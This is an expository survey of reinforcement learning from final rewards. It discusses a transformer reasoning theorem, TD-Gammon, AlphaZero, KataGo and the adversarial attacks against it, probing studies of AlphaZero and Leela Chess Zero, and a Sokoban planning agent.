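The theorems so far concern whether an agent can learn a good policy, not what structure develops inside it. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved a result about the procedure that a small transformer learns when it is rewarded only for its final answer. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

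The network receives a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of n points each, followed by a starting point on one of them. It writes points one at a time and stops when it writes the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 for the end of the chain it started on and 0 for the other. If the chains are 3→7→1→5 and 8→2→6→4 and the start is 7, the correct endpoint is 5, and the direct solution is to write 1 and then 5.

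If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the task for every chain length without intermediate steps. But the reward does not determine which steps the transformer takes. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed a network that moves back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily many steps before reaching the end, and it also earns almost the full reward.

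Whether training finds the direct route depends on the share of training examples that are easy. The s-simplicity mass of a training set is the probability that an example starts within s steps of the end of its chain. If each chain has 12 points and the starting point is equally likely to be any of the first 11, the 4-simplicity mass is 4/11.

The positive theorem applies when a fraction c of the training examples start within some fixed distance s of the end of the chain, and any others start further away than a fixed fraction of the chain's length, n. After training for a time of order n^2/(c × ε^2), the network moves to the next point on the chain with probability at least 1 − ε at every step. This holds for test examples of any difficulty, including routes longer than any in training. The negative theorem applies when every training example starts further from the end than some fixed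 fraction of n. The network's behaviour then stays within ε of its behaviour before training for a time of at least ε^2 × e^(κn), where κ is a positive constant independent of n.

This failure has a different cause from the lock's. An untrained network reaches the correct end about half the time, so it gets plenty of rewards. But it often jumps between chains, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, whatever it did before. If it had a 20% chance of jumping at each step, it would complete three steps without a jump 51% of the time, but 50 steps only about once in 70,000 attempts. On long examples, getting slightly better at following arrows therefore leaves its chance of winning at almost exactly 50%, so training has no detectable improvement to reinforce. On short examples, following the arrows a little more often noticeably raises the chance of winning, and the same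 skill then works on long ones.

The proof makes strong assumptions. The transformer has one layer and a simplified, linear form of attention, the mechanism that relates items in its input. Training changes only the attention weights and follows exact average gradients in continuous time. Before training, the network favours no particular point, but it already steps forwards more often than backwards. It can write only points and cannot repeat the previous one. The researchers think the condition that excludes examples of intermediate difficulty is probably a by-product of their proof.

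The experiments therefore removed most of these restrictions. One-layer linear transformers, trained from small random weights on starting points at every distance, solved all the test examples for chains of 4 and 8 points and 99.3% for chains of 12. They took the direct route in 100% of cases for 4 points, 99.3% for 8 and 94.2% for 12. Another network, trained on 12-point chains only from starts within four steps of the end, solved every test example by the direct route, including those that required 11 steps.

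The researchers also trained two language models with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on shuffled systems of equations. Each variable is 0 or 1 and may depend on up to two others. An example's difficulty is the length of the longest chain of dependencies leading to the answer. The reward depended only on the final answer and whether the response followed the required format. All tests used the hardest examples.

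| Training examples | Qwen, correct answers | Llama, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Only the easier two-thirds of levels | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Compared with the 50% expected from guessing, training on the hardest examples taught the models almost nothing. Variety alone does not explain the difference, because in a further test with Qwen, training on levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while training on levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. Models trained only on very easy examples also failed on the hardest level. The task has two possible answers, which closely matches the theoretical setting, where an untrained model wins half the time by chance. The contrast may therefore be less sharp in tasks where guessing rarely succeeds.

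Each point on the chain is an implicit subgoal in the same simple sense as the key in the key-and-door example. In a version of the equations task with a single chain of dependencies, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as first tracing the dependencies back from the target and then calculating forwards. Neither result demonstrates hierarchy. The chain-following network always uses the same rule to choose the next point from the current one, so its policy is flat. The theorem shows that training with an end-only reward can produce an efficient step-by-step procedure rather than a wasteful one, in a task where the input already gives the possible steps.

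These results imply that an agent rewarded only at the end must meet several conditions to learn. It must be able to recognise when it has returned to a relevant state, and its experience must cover the states that a good policy visits. Its network must be able to represent a good solution, and finding that solution must be computationally feasible. If the agent learns by small adjustments to its behaviour, some episodes must also be easy enough for a small improvement to change the chance of winning. None of these conditions requires a designer to name a subgoal, but adding easy examples still gives the agent substantial help. In a two-player game, self-play can provide easier opponents automatically, whereas a fixed puzzle has no easier version unless somebody makes one or the agent can start closer to the end.

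## AlphaZero and KataGo

Programs that learn board games by self-play are the clearest large-scale examples of learning from a single final reward. They receive one number when a game ends, and no part of the system sets subgoals. But the programs also have the rules built in, and the strongest ones use them to search ahead during training.

### TD-Gammon

The forerunner was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a small neural network that estimates the chances of four outcomes: a normal win or a double-value win (a "gammon") for either side. The program scores every legal move for its dice roll and plays the best one.

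The reward comes only at the end of the game, but the network learns after every move, when the program shifts its previous estimate towards its new one. After the last move, the program shifts the estimate towards the actual result. Value spreads backwards as it did in the key-and-door example, with a network in place of the table. A setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much of each correction also reaches earlier positions. With λ at 0.7, the estimate from five moves earlier receives 17% of the correction.

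Training began with random play on both sides. These games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in human games, but they did end, so the program always got a result to learn from. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and to play safe. The best network given only the raw board trained on 200,000 games and reached a strong intermediate level, roughly equal to Neurogammon, an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games.

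The version that nearly matched the world's best players also used hand-made input features encoding expert concepts, which Tesauro took from Neurogammon. Later versions added a shallow search. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. The features changed the network's input but not its reward.

### The training loop

In 2017 DeepMind dispensed with both human games and hand-made features. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from random play. It has one network, which takes the current board and recent history and produces two outputs. The policy output p gives a probability for each move, and the value output v estimates the result for the player to move. Training repeats five steps:

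1. The program plays a game against itself.
2. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which consists of many simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move. U is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path.
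3. The program converts the number of visits to each move into probabilities π, and picks its move from them. It stores π as the policy target for that position.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Every stored position receives z, from the point of view of the player to move, as its value target.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss, and the next games use the improved network.

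The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal the search's. The third keeps the weights small, and the constant c sets its strength.

Suppose that a position has three legal moves and the search runs 800 simulations:

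| Move | Network's probability p | Visits | Policy target π |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 200 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 560 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.10 | 40 | 0.05 |

The policy term is 1.09, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the target. With a network value of 0.2, the value term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 if the player lost and (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 if the player won. The game's result affects only the value term, so training makes move B more likely even if the player chose B and lost.

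AlphaZero applies nearly the same loop to chess, shogi and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it scores a draw as 0 and uses 800 simulations per move in training, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero trained on chess for nine hours, using thousands of specialised processors. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

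### One result and many targets

AlphaZero's only reward is the result of the game, but the search it runs before each move also produces a training target for its policy. A chess game of 80 half-moves therefore yields one reward and 80 policy targets. This dense training signal is the most important qualification to the claim that AlphaZero learned from wins and losses alone.

At every move, the network learns to imitate the search, which plays much better than the network does alone. Silver and colleagues measured the difference for AlphaGo Zero in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point advantage means winning about 75% of games. The network rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. The first published AlphaGo, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, rated 3,144.

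The search gets information only from the network's value estimates, which come from the results of earlier games, and from the rules, which determine what position follows any sequence of moves and who has won a finished game. At the start of training, the estimates are worthless, so the search can find useful information only where its simulations reach the end of a game. Good estimates presumably spread backwards from there, much as the marks do in a tablebase.

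AlphaZero ultimately learns what is good from game results, but it needs the rules to turn that knowledge into a training target for each move. A robot without a perfect simulator in which to try out actions lacks this advantage. Silver and colleagues list AlphaZero's other domain knowledge: its inputs and outputs match the grid of the board, it adjusts its exploratory noise for the typical number of legal moves, and it stops very long games. None of this is a subgoal. The policy target is a recommendation for the next move, and the search works through single moves, with no higher level that could select an aim such as attacking the king.

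Even the final result sometimes depends on the network. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) analysed a run in which, in 80% of games, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less. The program played the other 20% to the end.

### How self-play keeps the reward informative

An agent pressing buttons at random opened the 20-press lock about once in a million episodes. Self-play avoids this long wait for a first success because each player faces an opponent of its own strength. Go normally has no draws, since the second player receives 7.5 points in compensation, called komi. Each game therefore adds one win and one loss to the data, whether the players are beginners or stronger than any human.

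The balance matters because a learner gets the most information from results that are hard to predict. A game that either side is equally likely to win provides one bit of information. If a learner wins only once in 10,000 games, each result provides about 0.0015 bits on average. An untrained network would win roughly that often against Stockfish, or less.

Chess is less favourable because many games between strong players are drawn. Two copies of one network might also play the same game repeatedly, so AlphaZero adds noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, it also chose the first 30 half-moves of each game partly at random.

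A program that wins in self-play has beaten only its current version, which is a weaker achievement than playing well against every opponent. It could keep winning half its games while both sides shared a blind spot.

### KataGo and a more detailed result

If receiving only one result per game limits how fast a program learns, a more detailed account of the result should speed up learning. KataGo, an open-source Go program, is the best test of this. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) kept AlphaZero's basic loop but added several improvements. KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go, after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, using about a fiftieth of ELF OpenGo's computation.

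At the end of a game of Go, each point on the board belongs to the player who occupies or surrounds it, and the player with more points after komi wins. KataGo's network predicts the winner, as AlphaZero's does, but it also predicts the owner of every point and the final score. On a full-size board, ownership adds 361 labels to the single label for the result.

Wu explains the benefit in terms of credit assignment. Suppose a player loses because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't identify which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership labels show where the network's prediction was wrong, so the network should need fewer games to correct the mistake. Wu suggests the same approach will help whenever the outcome is a sum or a logical combination of smaller events.

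To measure each improvement, Wu repeated the first two days or so of training with one component missing:

| Component removed | Elo rating | Elo lost | Training time saved by the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 0 | – |
| Ownership and score prediction | 1,139 | 190 | 1.65 times faster |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1,153 | 176 | 1.60 times faster |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimisations | 1,168 | 161 | 1.55 times faster |
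| Varying the amount of search | 1,242 | 87 | 1.37 times faster |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 74 | 1.30 times faster |
| Forced exploration and cleaned policy targets | 1,276 | 53 | 1.25 times faster |

Predicting ownership and score brought the largest gain. A difference of 190 points means the full version would win about three games in four against the version without these predictions. The benefit lasted to the end of the shorter runs, when the networks already played at about the level of human professionals. Wu removed both predictions together, so the experiment does not show how much predicting ownership contributed by itself.

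Varying the amount of search also helps because game results are scarce. At first KataGo ran a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of its turns and a quick search of 100 on the others. It trained only on the turns with a full search, because a quick search doesn't improve much on the network's own choice of move. The average was 225 simulations per turn, so the same computation produced about 2.7 times as many moves as running a full search on every turn. It also produced correspondingly more finished games, which supply the value targets.

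The ownership labels all describe the final position, and KataGo gets no reward for owning a point in the middle of the game, so ownership prediction is not reward shaping. The labels break down the outcome by area of the board, but the network still has to learn what leads to that outcome. Training on this more detailed result made learning faster by a factor of 1.65, but at least in this case it was not necessary, since AlphaGo Zero became superhuman without it.

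KataGo is not a pure case of learning from a win-or-lose reward, because its search also rewards a larger winning margin, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. On a full-size board, finishing 20 points ahead of the predicted score initially added about 0.26 to the program's utility, compared with a difference of 2 between winning and losing. This incentive depends on predicting the score, so it may account for part of the measured gain. KataGo's inputs also include Go knowledge, such as which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a chase that may cross the whole board. AlphaGo Zero had to learn about ladders on its own and did so only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

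### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it showed a grasp of territory and of which groups would survive. These changes are only behavioural evidence about whether it had learned subgoals.

McGrath and colleagues tested whether chess concepts could be predicted from the network's activations, using positions from 100,000 human games. Some concepts came from Stockfish's evaluation function, including king safety, threats and mobility. The researchers wrote another 116 themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. For each concept, they trained linear probes on the activations of each of the network's 20 blocks, at many points during its million-step training run. As controls, they also trained probes on the raw input, and trained probes to predict random numbers instead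 of concepts.

They scored the probes for numerical concepts by r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Many concepts started to become readable around 32,000 steps, when the network's choice of opening moves was also changing rapidly. Stockfish's overall score was almost unreadable early in training, but by 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth block predicted it with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results. Some concepts, especially those about pawns, never became readable.

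The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from sets of human concepts. Early in training, the count of pieces predicted it best. King safety and mobility became important much later. These results support what Richard Sutton said about AlphaZero and king safety, but not his further claim that the program arrives at subgoals.

A concept such as king safety describes the current position, whereas a subgoal is something the player tries to bring about. Even for concepts, a probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. The network might also represent something that merely accompanies king safety, which a probe cannot distinguish from king safety itself. In one of the paper's results, the probe for Stockfish's score had found a quantity close to that score but systematically different from it. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe overestimated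 White's position relative to Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's basic evaluation can ignore such captures because its search deals with them separately.

If AlphaZero uses king safety to estimate value, it will tend to choose moves that make its king safer, and a safe king is then an implicit subgoal in the same simple sense as holding the key. Showing more than that would require an intervention, which McGrath and colleagues explain is difficult in chess because the concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen shields its king from attack, an experimenter cannot move the queen out of danger without putting the king in check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that never occurs in play, so that its output means little. Probing also showed that the network represents whether the opponent threatens immediate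 mate, which suggests that it looks at least one move ahead.

Other studies come closer to showing that AlphaZero uses the concepts that can be read from its network. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied AlphaZero in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and combined probes with behavioural tests of whether the program could use a concept to win. By the end of training, AlphaZero passed the tests for all the helpful concepts. Results improved about halfway through training, and the full program with search passed before the policy network alone did, which is expected if the policy learns from the search. These tests show competence with a concept, but an agent that recognised each winning move separately could also pass them.

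*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched for chess concepts that human games lack. The researchers extracted patterns from AlphaZero's activations and kept only those they could teach to another AI agent. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied puzzles based on these patterns. So the network's knowledge goes beyond human chess theory, but a new concept needs the same further evidence before it counts as a subgoal.

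### How much of the game self-play covers

AlphaZero could do without subgoals the way a tablebase does only if self-play had explored nearly every position, and it came nowhere near that. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi. In Go, each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which allows about 1.7 × 10^172 arrangements. The computer scientist John Tromp calculated that about 2.1 × 10^170 of them are legal.

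The next table compares these numbers with the 2017 training runs. Its counts of positions examined are deliberate overestimates, because they assume that games lasted 512 half-moves and that each of the 800 simulations before a move reached a new position.

| Game | Positions | Training games | Positions examined | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 10^47 | 44 million | 1.8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^−34 |
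| Shogi | 10^71 | 24 million | 9.8 × 10^12 | 10^−58 |
| Go | 2.1 × 10^170 | 21 million | 8.6 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^−158 |

DeepMind later gave the training time for Go as 13 days, compared with 34 hours for the run in the table. But even a run a thousand times longer would make no practical difference to these shares. AlphaZero plays well because its network generalises from the positions it has seen to similar ones.

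Most legal positions are irrelevant to good play, and the coverage theorems require data only on the states that a good policy visits. In a two-player game, however, those states also depend on the opponent. Self-play covers the positions that arise between copies of the same program, but a different opponent can steer the game to positions outside that set.

Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to do this to KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and its latest networks had received about 30 times as much training as the ones in Wu's paper. The adversary also learned by a method like AlphaZero's, but it played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. It trained against weaker versions of KataGo first and then stronger ones, so it too had easy opponents at the start.

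The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo's network playing without search. When KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough for superhuman play, the adversary still won 973 of 1,000 games. The adversary is otherwise a poor player, and human amateurs can beat it. Its main strategy is to let KataGo surround a small group of stones with a closed ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts have learned this strategy and used it against strong Go programs without a computer's help.

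Positions with such rings are rare when KataGo plays itself. Wu had added variety to the training games. About 5% of them branched off after a randomly chosen opening move, and the program also tried alternative moves in 2.5% of positions. An opponent searching for weaknesses found the flaw, which this random variation had not exposed.

KataGo judges the safety of groups very accurately in ordinary positions, and a probe for group safety would probably score well on those positions. But its errors on rings suggest that it relies on something that merely coincides with safety in most games. McGrath and colleagues had raised this possibility about their own probes.

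KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to the training data. The original adversary then won only 118 of 2,000 games in one test against an updated network and none of 400 in another. But after further training, the adversary could beat the updated networks too.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences more systematically. The first added examples of the attack to KataGo's training, as the developers had done. The second alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Since the transformer was vulnerable too, the type of network cannot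 fully explain the vulnerability.

These results date from June 2024 and do not establish how vulnerable Go programs are in 2026. Resisting the old attacks would be poor evidence that a program is safe, because the updated KataGo networks resisted those attacks and still lost to an adversary trained against the updated networks.

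## Leela Chess Zero and look-ahead inside the network

When AlphaZero plays a sacrifice that gains an advantage several moves later, its search may be entirely responsible. The search explicitly examines future positions, so strong play does not show whether the network has also learned to look ahead. Researchers can test the network alone in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. They switch off the search, give the network a single position, and take the move to which it assigns the highest probability. Any look-ahead must then be learned and happen inside the network, in one pass from input to output.

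The network plays well even without search. A bot running a slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. The network in the main studies is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and 24 attention heads in each layer carry information between squares. The probability of a move depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, which gives researchers an idea of where to look for information about future moves.

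The network learned by supervised training on searches that an earlier model had run, not from wins and losses alone, as Jenner, Kapur and colleagues explain in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a newer Leela network, BT4, which has the same training targets as AlphaZero. Look-ahead would clearly help a network that must reproduce the conclusions of a long search in one pass. The designers also built in some chess knowledge, since the input for each square records which other squares a piece could reach from it in one move. Leela is therefore evidence that look-ahead develops without anyone programming it, but not that a reward at the end of the game is enough to produce it.

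### Three lines of evidence

Jenner and colleagues wanted positions that simple rules of thumb would get wrong. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which only one move wins and the best line lasts at least three half-moves: the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- A much weaker Leela network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves a probability of 10% or less.
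- The full network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4.

The first evidence comes from activation patching, which tests whether a network needs the information stored in a particular place. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and on an altered board that differs by one pawn or the position of one piece. They then repeat the original run, but replace the activations at one square and layer with those from the altered board. If the correct move becomes less likely, the original activations held information the network was using. The researchers choose alterations that ruin the correct move according to the full network but barely affect the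 weaker network, so that the difference matters mainly to a deeper analysis.

They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the follow-up's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. As a control, they patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first move and the follow-up. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

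The second line of evidence comes from an attention head, L12H12, which affected the output more than any other head. It often carries information from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

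Other heads connect squares between which a knight, bishop or rook could move. If the follow-up is a rook move, the rook heads could help compute what the rook would attack from its new square. The researchers tested this on puzzles that continue beyond the follow-up. They blocked the information that leaves the follow-up's landing square through the heads for the piece that made the move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square instead, made little difference.

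The third line of evidence is a probe that predicts the landing square of the follow-up move from the network's activations, given the landing square of the first move. It was right in 92% of puzzles it had not been trained on. The same kind of probe was right in only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the first probe's accuracy came mostly from what the network had learned.

These results are much stronger than the evidence that AlphaZero represents king safety, because they show that Leela uses the information to choose its move. But they apply to a narrow set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the remaining puzzles, where removing the key weight in L12H12 matters less than removing the other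 4,095 weights together.

Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they did not identify the complete algorithm. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, sets a stricter standard that chess players call calculation, which means making moves in one's head and evaluating the resulting position. Jenner and colleagues' experiments show that a future move affects the present choice, but not that the network constructs the future position and evaluates it.

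### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and reported that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead. These are half-moves, counted from the move about to be played, so the seventh is the player's fourth turn. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the landing square of the player's third turn has a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. For the fourth turn, which Cruz studied in about 2,200 puzzles, the effect is small, and a probe does only slightly better than it does on a random network.

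The strength of the effect also depends on where the moves land. It is strongest when the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved and the player then moves somewhere else. It is weaker when all three moves land on different squares, and weakest when the player captures on the square where the opponent has just moved. This order is roughly the same wherever the three moves come in the line, although some types of puzzle do not fit it. Head L12H12 also carries information back from later turns, especially in lines that end in checkmate, while head L12H17 matters more in other lines.

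Cruz also tested whether the network considers alternative lines. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 were suitable. In each, the network gave two first moves a probability of at least 30% and was confident about how both lines would continue. Patching the square where one line's follow-up move lands often made the other line's first move more likely, as expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. The samples were small, with 36 to 111 puzzles of each type.

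Cruz leaves open whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The network reuses one mechanism at different depths, which suggests something more general than memorised positions. But the mechanism depends on particular sequences of captures, as one would also expect if the network had learned common tactical patterns and the squares where they usually end.

### Solutions that the final layers override

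Even when the look-ahead works, the network may play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the network's top-ranked move after each layer by cancelling the contributions of all later layers. Playing strength rose from 609 Elo after the first layer to 1,670 after the second-to-last and 2,268 for the complete network. In some puzzles, however, which the researchers call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first after an earlier layer but not in the complete network. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved.

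The researchers repeated all three tests on these positions to check whether a failure of look-ahead was the explanation. The follow-up move's landing square was again unusually important. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, removing the key weight in L12H12 had a larger effect than removing the other 4,095. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, though probes on a random network also did worse on the forgotten ones.

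The network seems instead to favour safer moves. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead of a check or capture. The researchers calculated how much the moves favoured by each layer would change Stockfish's scores for king safety and threats. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and the later ones increasingly favoured safe moves.

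The researchers then changed the activations in the second-to-last layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. With this change, the network solved 92.4% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles, up from 88.6%, and 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random changes helped much less. The result supports their explanation, but winning moves in puzzles are often sacrifices, so any push towards attacking play should help. The network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than remove an override.

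When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move, so the training target was not at fault. The network had probably not been trained on these positions and had instead generalised from ordinary games, in which caution is usually sensible.

A newer Leela network shows a similar conflict in a simpler position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, decomposed BT4's activations into many separate features, some of which correspond to recognisable chess facts. In one position White can mate at once, but the network slightly preferred another move. Switching off a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 reversed the preference:

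| Move | Normal probability | Pawn feature switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, mate | 28.8% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7, check | 35.8% | 1.2% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.3% |

Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that assess defence. They also found that the network's top two moves in a position usually depend on different features. The 100 most influential features for each move overlapped by only 7% on average, which suggests that the network evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel.

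Finding a working mechanism is therefore not enough to predict what a network will do. In the forgotten puzzles, a researcher who relied on the probe would expect Leela to play the winning line, but someone who saw only its moves would conclude that it had missed the line. Similarly, a network may represent a subgoal but not act on it because other preferences outweigh it.

### Look-ahead is not yet a subgoal

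A network can represent a future move without holding a subgoal. In the knight sacrifice, the follow-up is checkmate, which is the final goal. In longer puzzles, the follow-up is an intermediate step that affects the present move, so it is an implicit subgoal in a weak sense. But patching mainly shows that the network depends on information about the follow-up. A stronger test would swap one intended follow-up for another, as with the key and the lamp. Cruz's experiment with two lines comes closest to this.

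A subgoal in chess can also last much longer than these puzzles. A player may spend ten moves getting a knight to d5, changing its route when the opponent's replies require it. The version of Leela that Jenner et al. and Cruz studied takes only the current board as input and keeps no activations between turns. It would have to compute the same aim again each turn, whereas a recurrent network can carry a plan forward in its activations. The aim could still last in the sense that the same feature reappeared each turn and influenced the move.

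To test for subgoals, researchers would have to follow a feature through whole games, alter it over several turns, and check that it had the same effect in unrelated positions. None of the Leela studies does this. They analyse isolated positions, mostly with short forced lines. The attention head L12H12 performs a reusable computation, but it is not a unit of behaviour that a higher level selects. *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces* (2026) reports that research on chess programs still concentrates on single moves, and that no existing approach tracks strategic intention over a sequence of positions.

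How long a model keeps a subgoal seems to matter when designers supply the subgoals. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) tested a language model with a built-in subgoal module. The model's prediction error was 1.640 without the module, 1.674 when the module replaced the subgoal at every step, and 1.544 when it kept each subgoal for three steps.

The closest test for lasting, reusable units comes from outside chess. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Although the data did not name the agents' goals, in a grid world a probe could read the agent's current destination from the network's activations. The researchers then trained a small controller for each destination, which altered the activations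 so that the agent went there. Switching between controllers let the agent complete longer tasks with the destinations in new orders. In another experiment, an added network learned without labels which controller to apply and when to switch.

These units last for many steps, work in new combinations and respond to a higher-level choice, so the complete system is hierarchical. But the networks learned by imitating experts whose behaviour already had this structure, and the researchers added the higher level as a separate component. The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict single actions and observations can learn units from which a hierarchy can be built. It does not show that a reward for winning would produce a hierarchy.

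## A Sokoban agent whose plans can be read

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The levels in this research have four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 × 8 squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner that is not a target is stuck there and the level is lost, although the player can go on moving. Planning ahead therefore helps, which makes Sokoban a good place to look for plans that last. The best-studied Sokoban agent has a memory that carries over from one step to the next, whereas the Leela network had to work everything out again at each move.

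Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this agent, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. It is model-free, meaning it has no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. Training makes an action more likely if it led to a higher return than the agent's value function predicted, and less likely if it led to a lower one.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each run is called a tick, so information can spread across the board over several ticks.

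After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new levels at the standard difficulty. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an earlier agent that simulates future steps with a learned model solved 84%. Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% of them but took 10 hours, while a larger DRC solved 80% in under 48 minutes.

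### The reward

Guez and colleagues list the rewards in their appendix:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Solving the level | +10 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
| Each step | −0.01 |

The designers used reward shaping to make "box on target" an explicit subgoal, so the reward does not come only at the end. Without discounting, an agent that starts with no boxes on targets and solves the level in 50 steps earns 13.5. An agent that places three boxes and then runs out of time after 120 steps earns 1.8. The penalty for removing a box means that the agent gains nothing by pushing the same box on and off a target. An untrained agent moving at random will push one box onto a target long before it places all four, so it has something to learn from early in training.

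The Sokoban agent therefore cannot show that rewarding only wins produces the aim of getting boxes onto targets. But the reward does not specify which target each box should go to, by what route, or in what order. It can even encourage mistakes, since pushing a box onto the nearest target earns 1 whether or not the box then blocks the way to the other targets. The agent had to learn to handle these problems from the results of its play.

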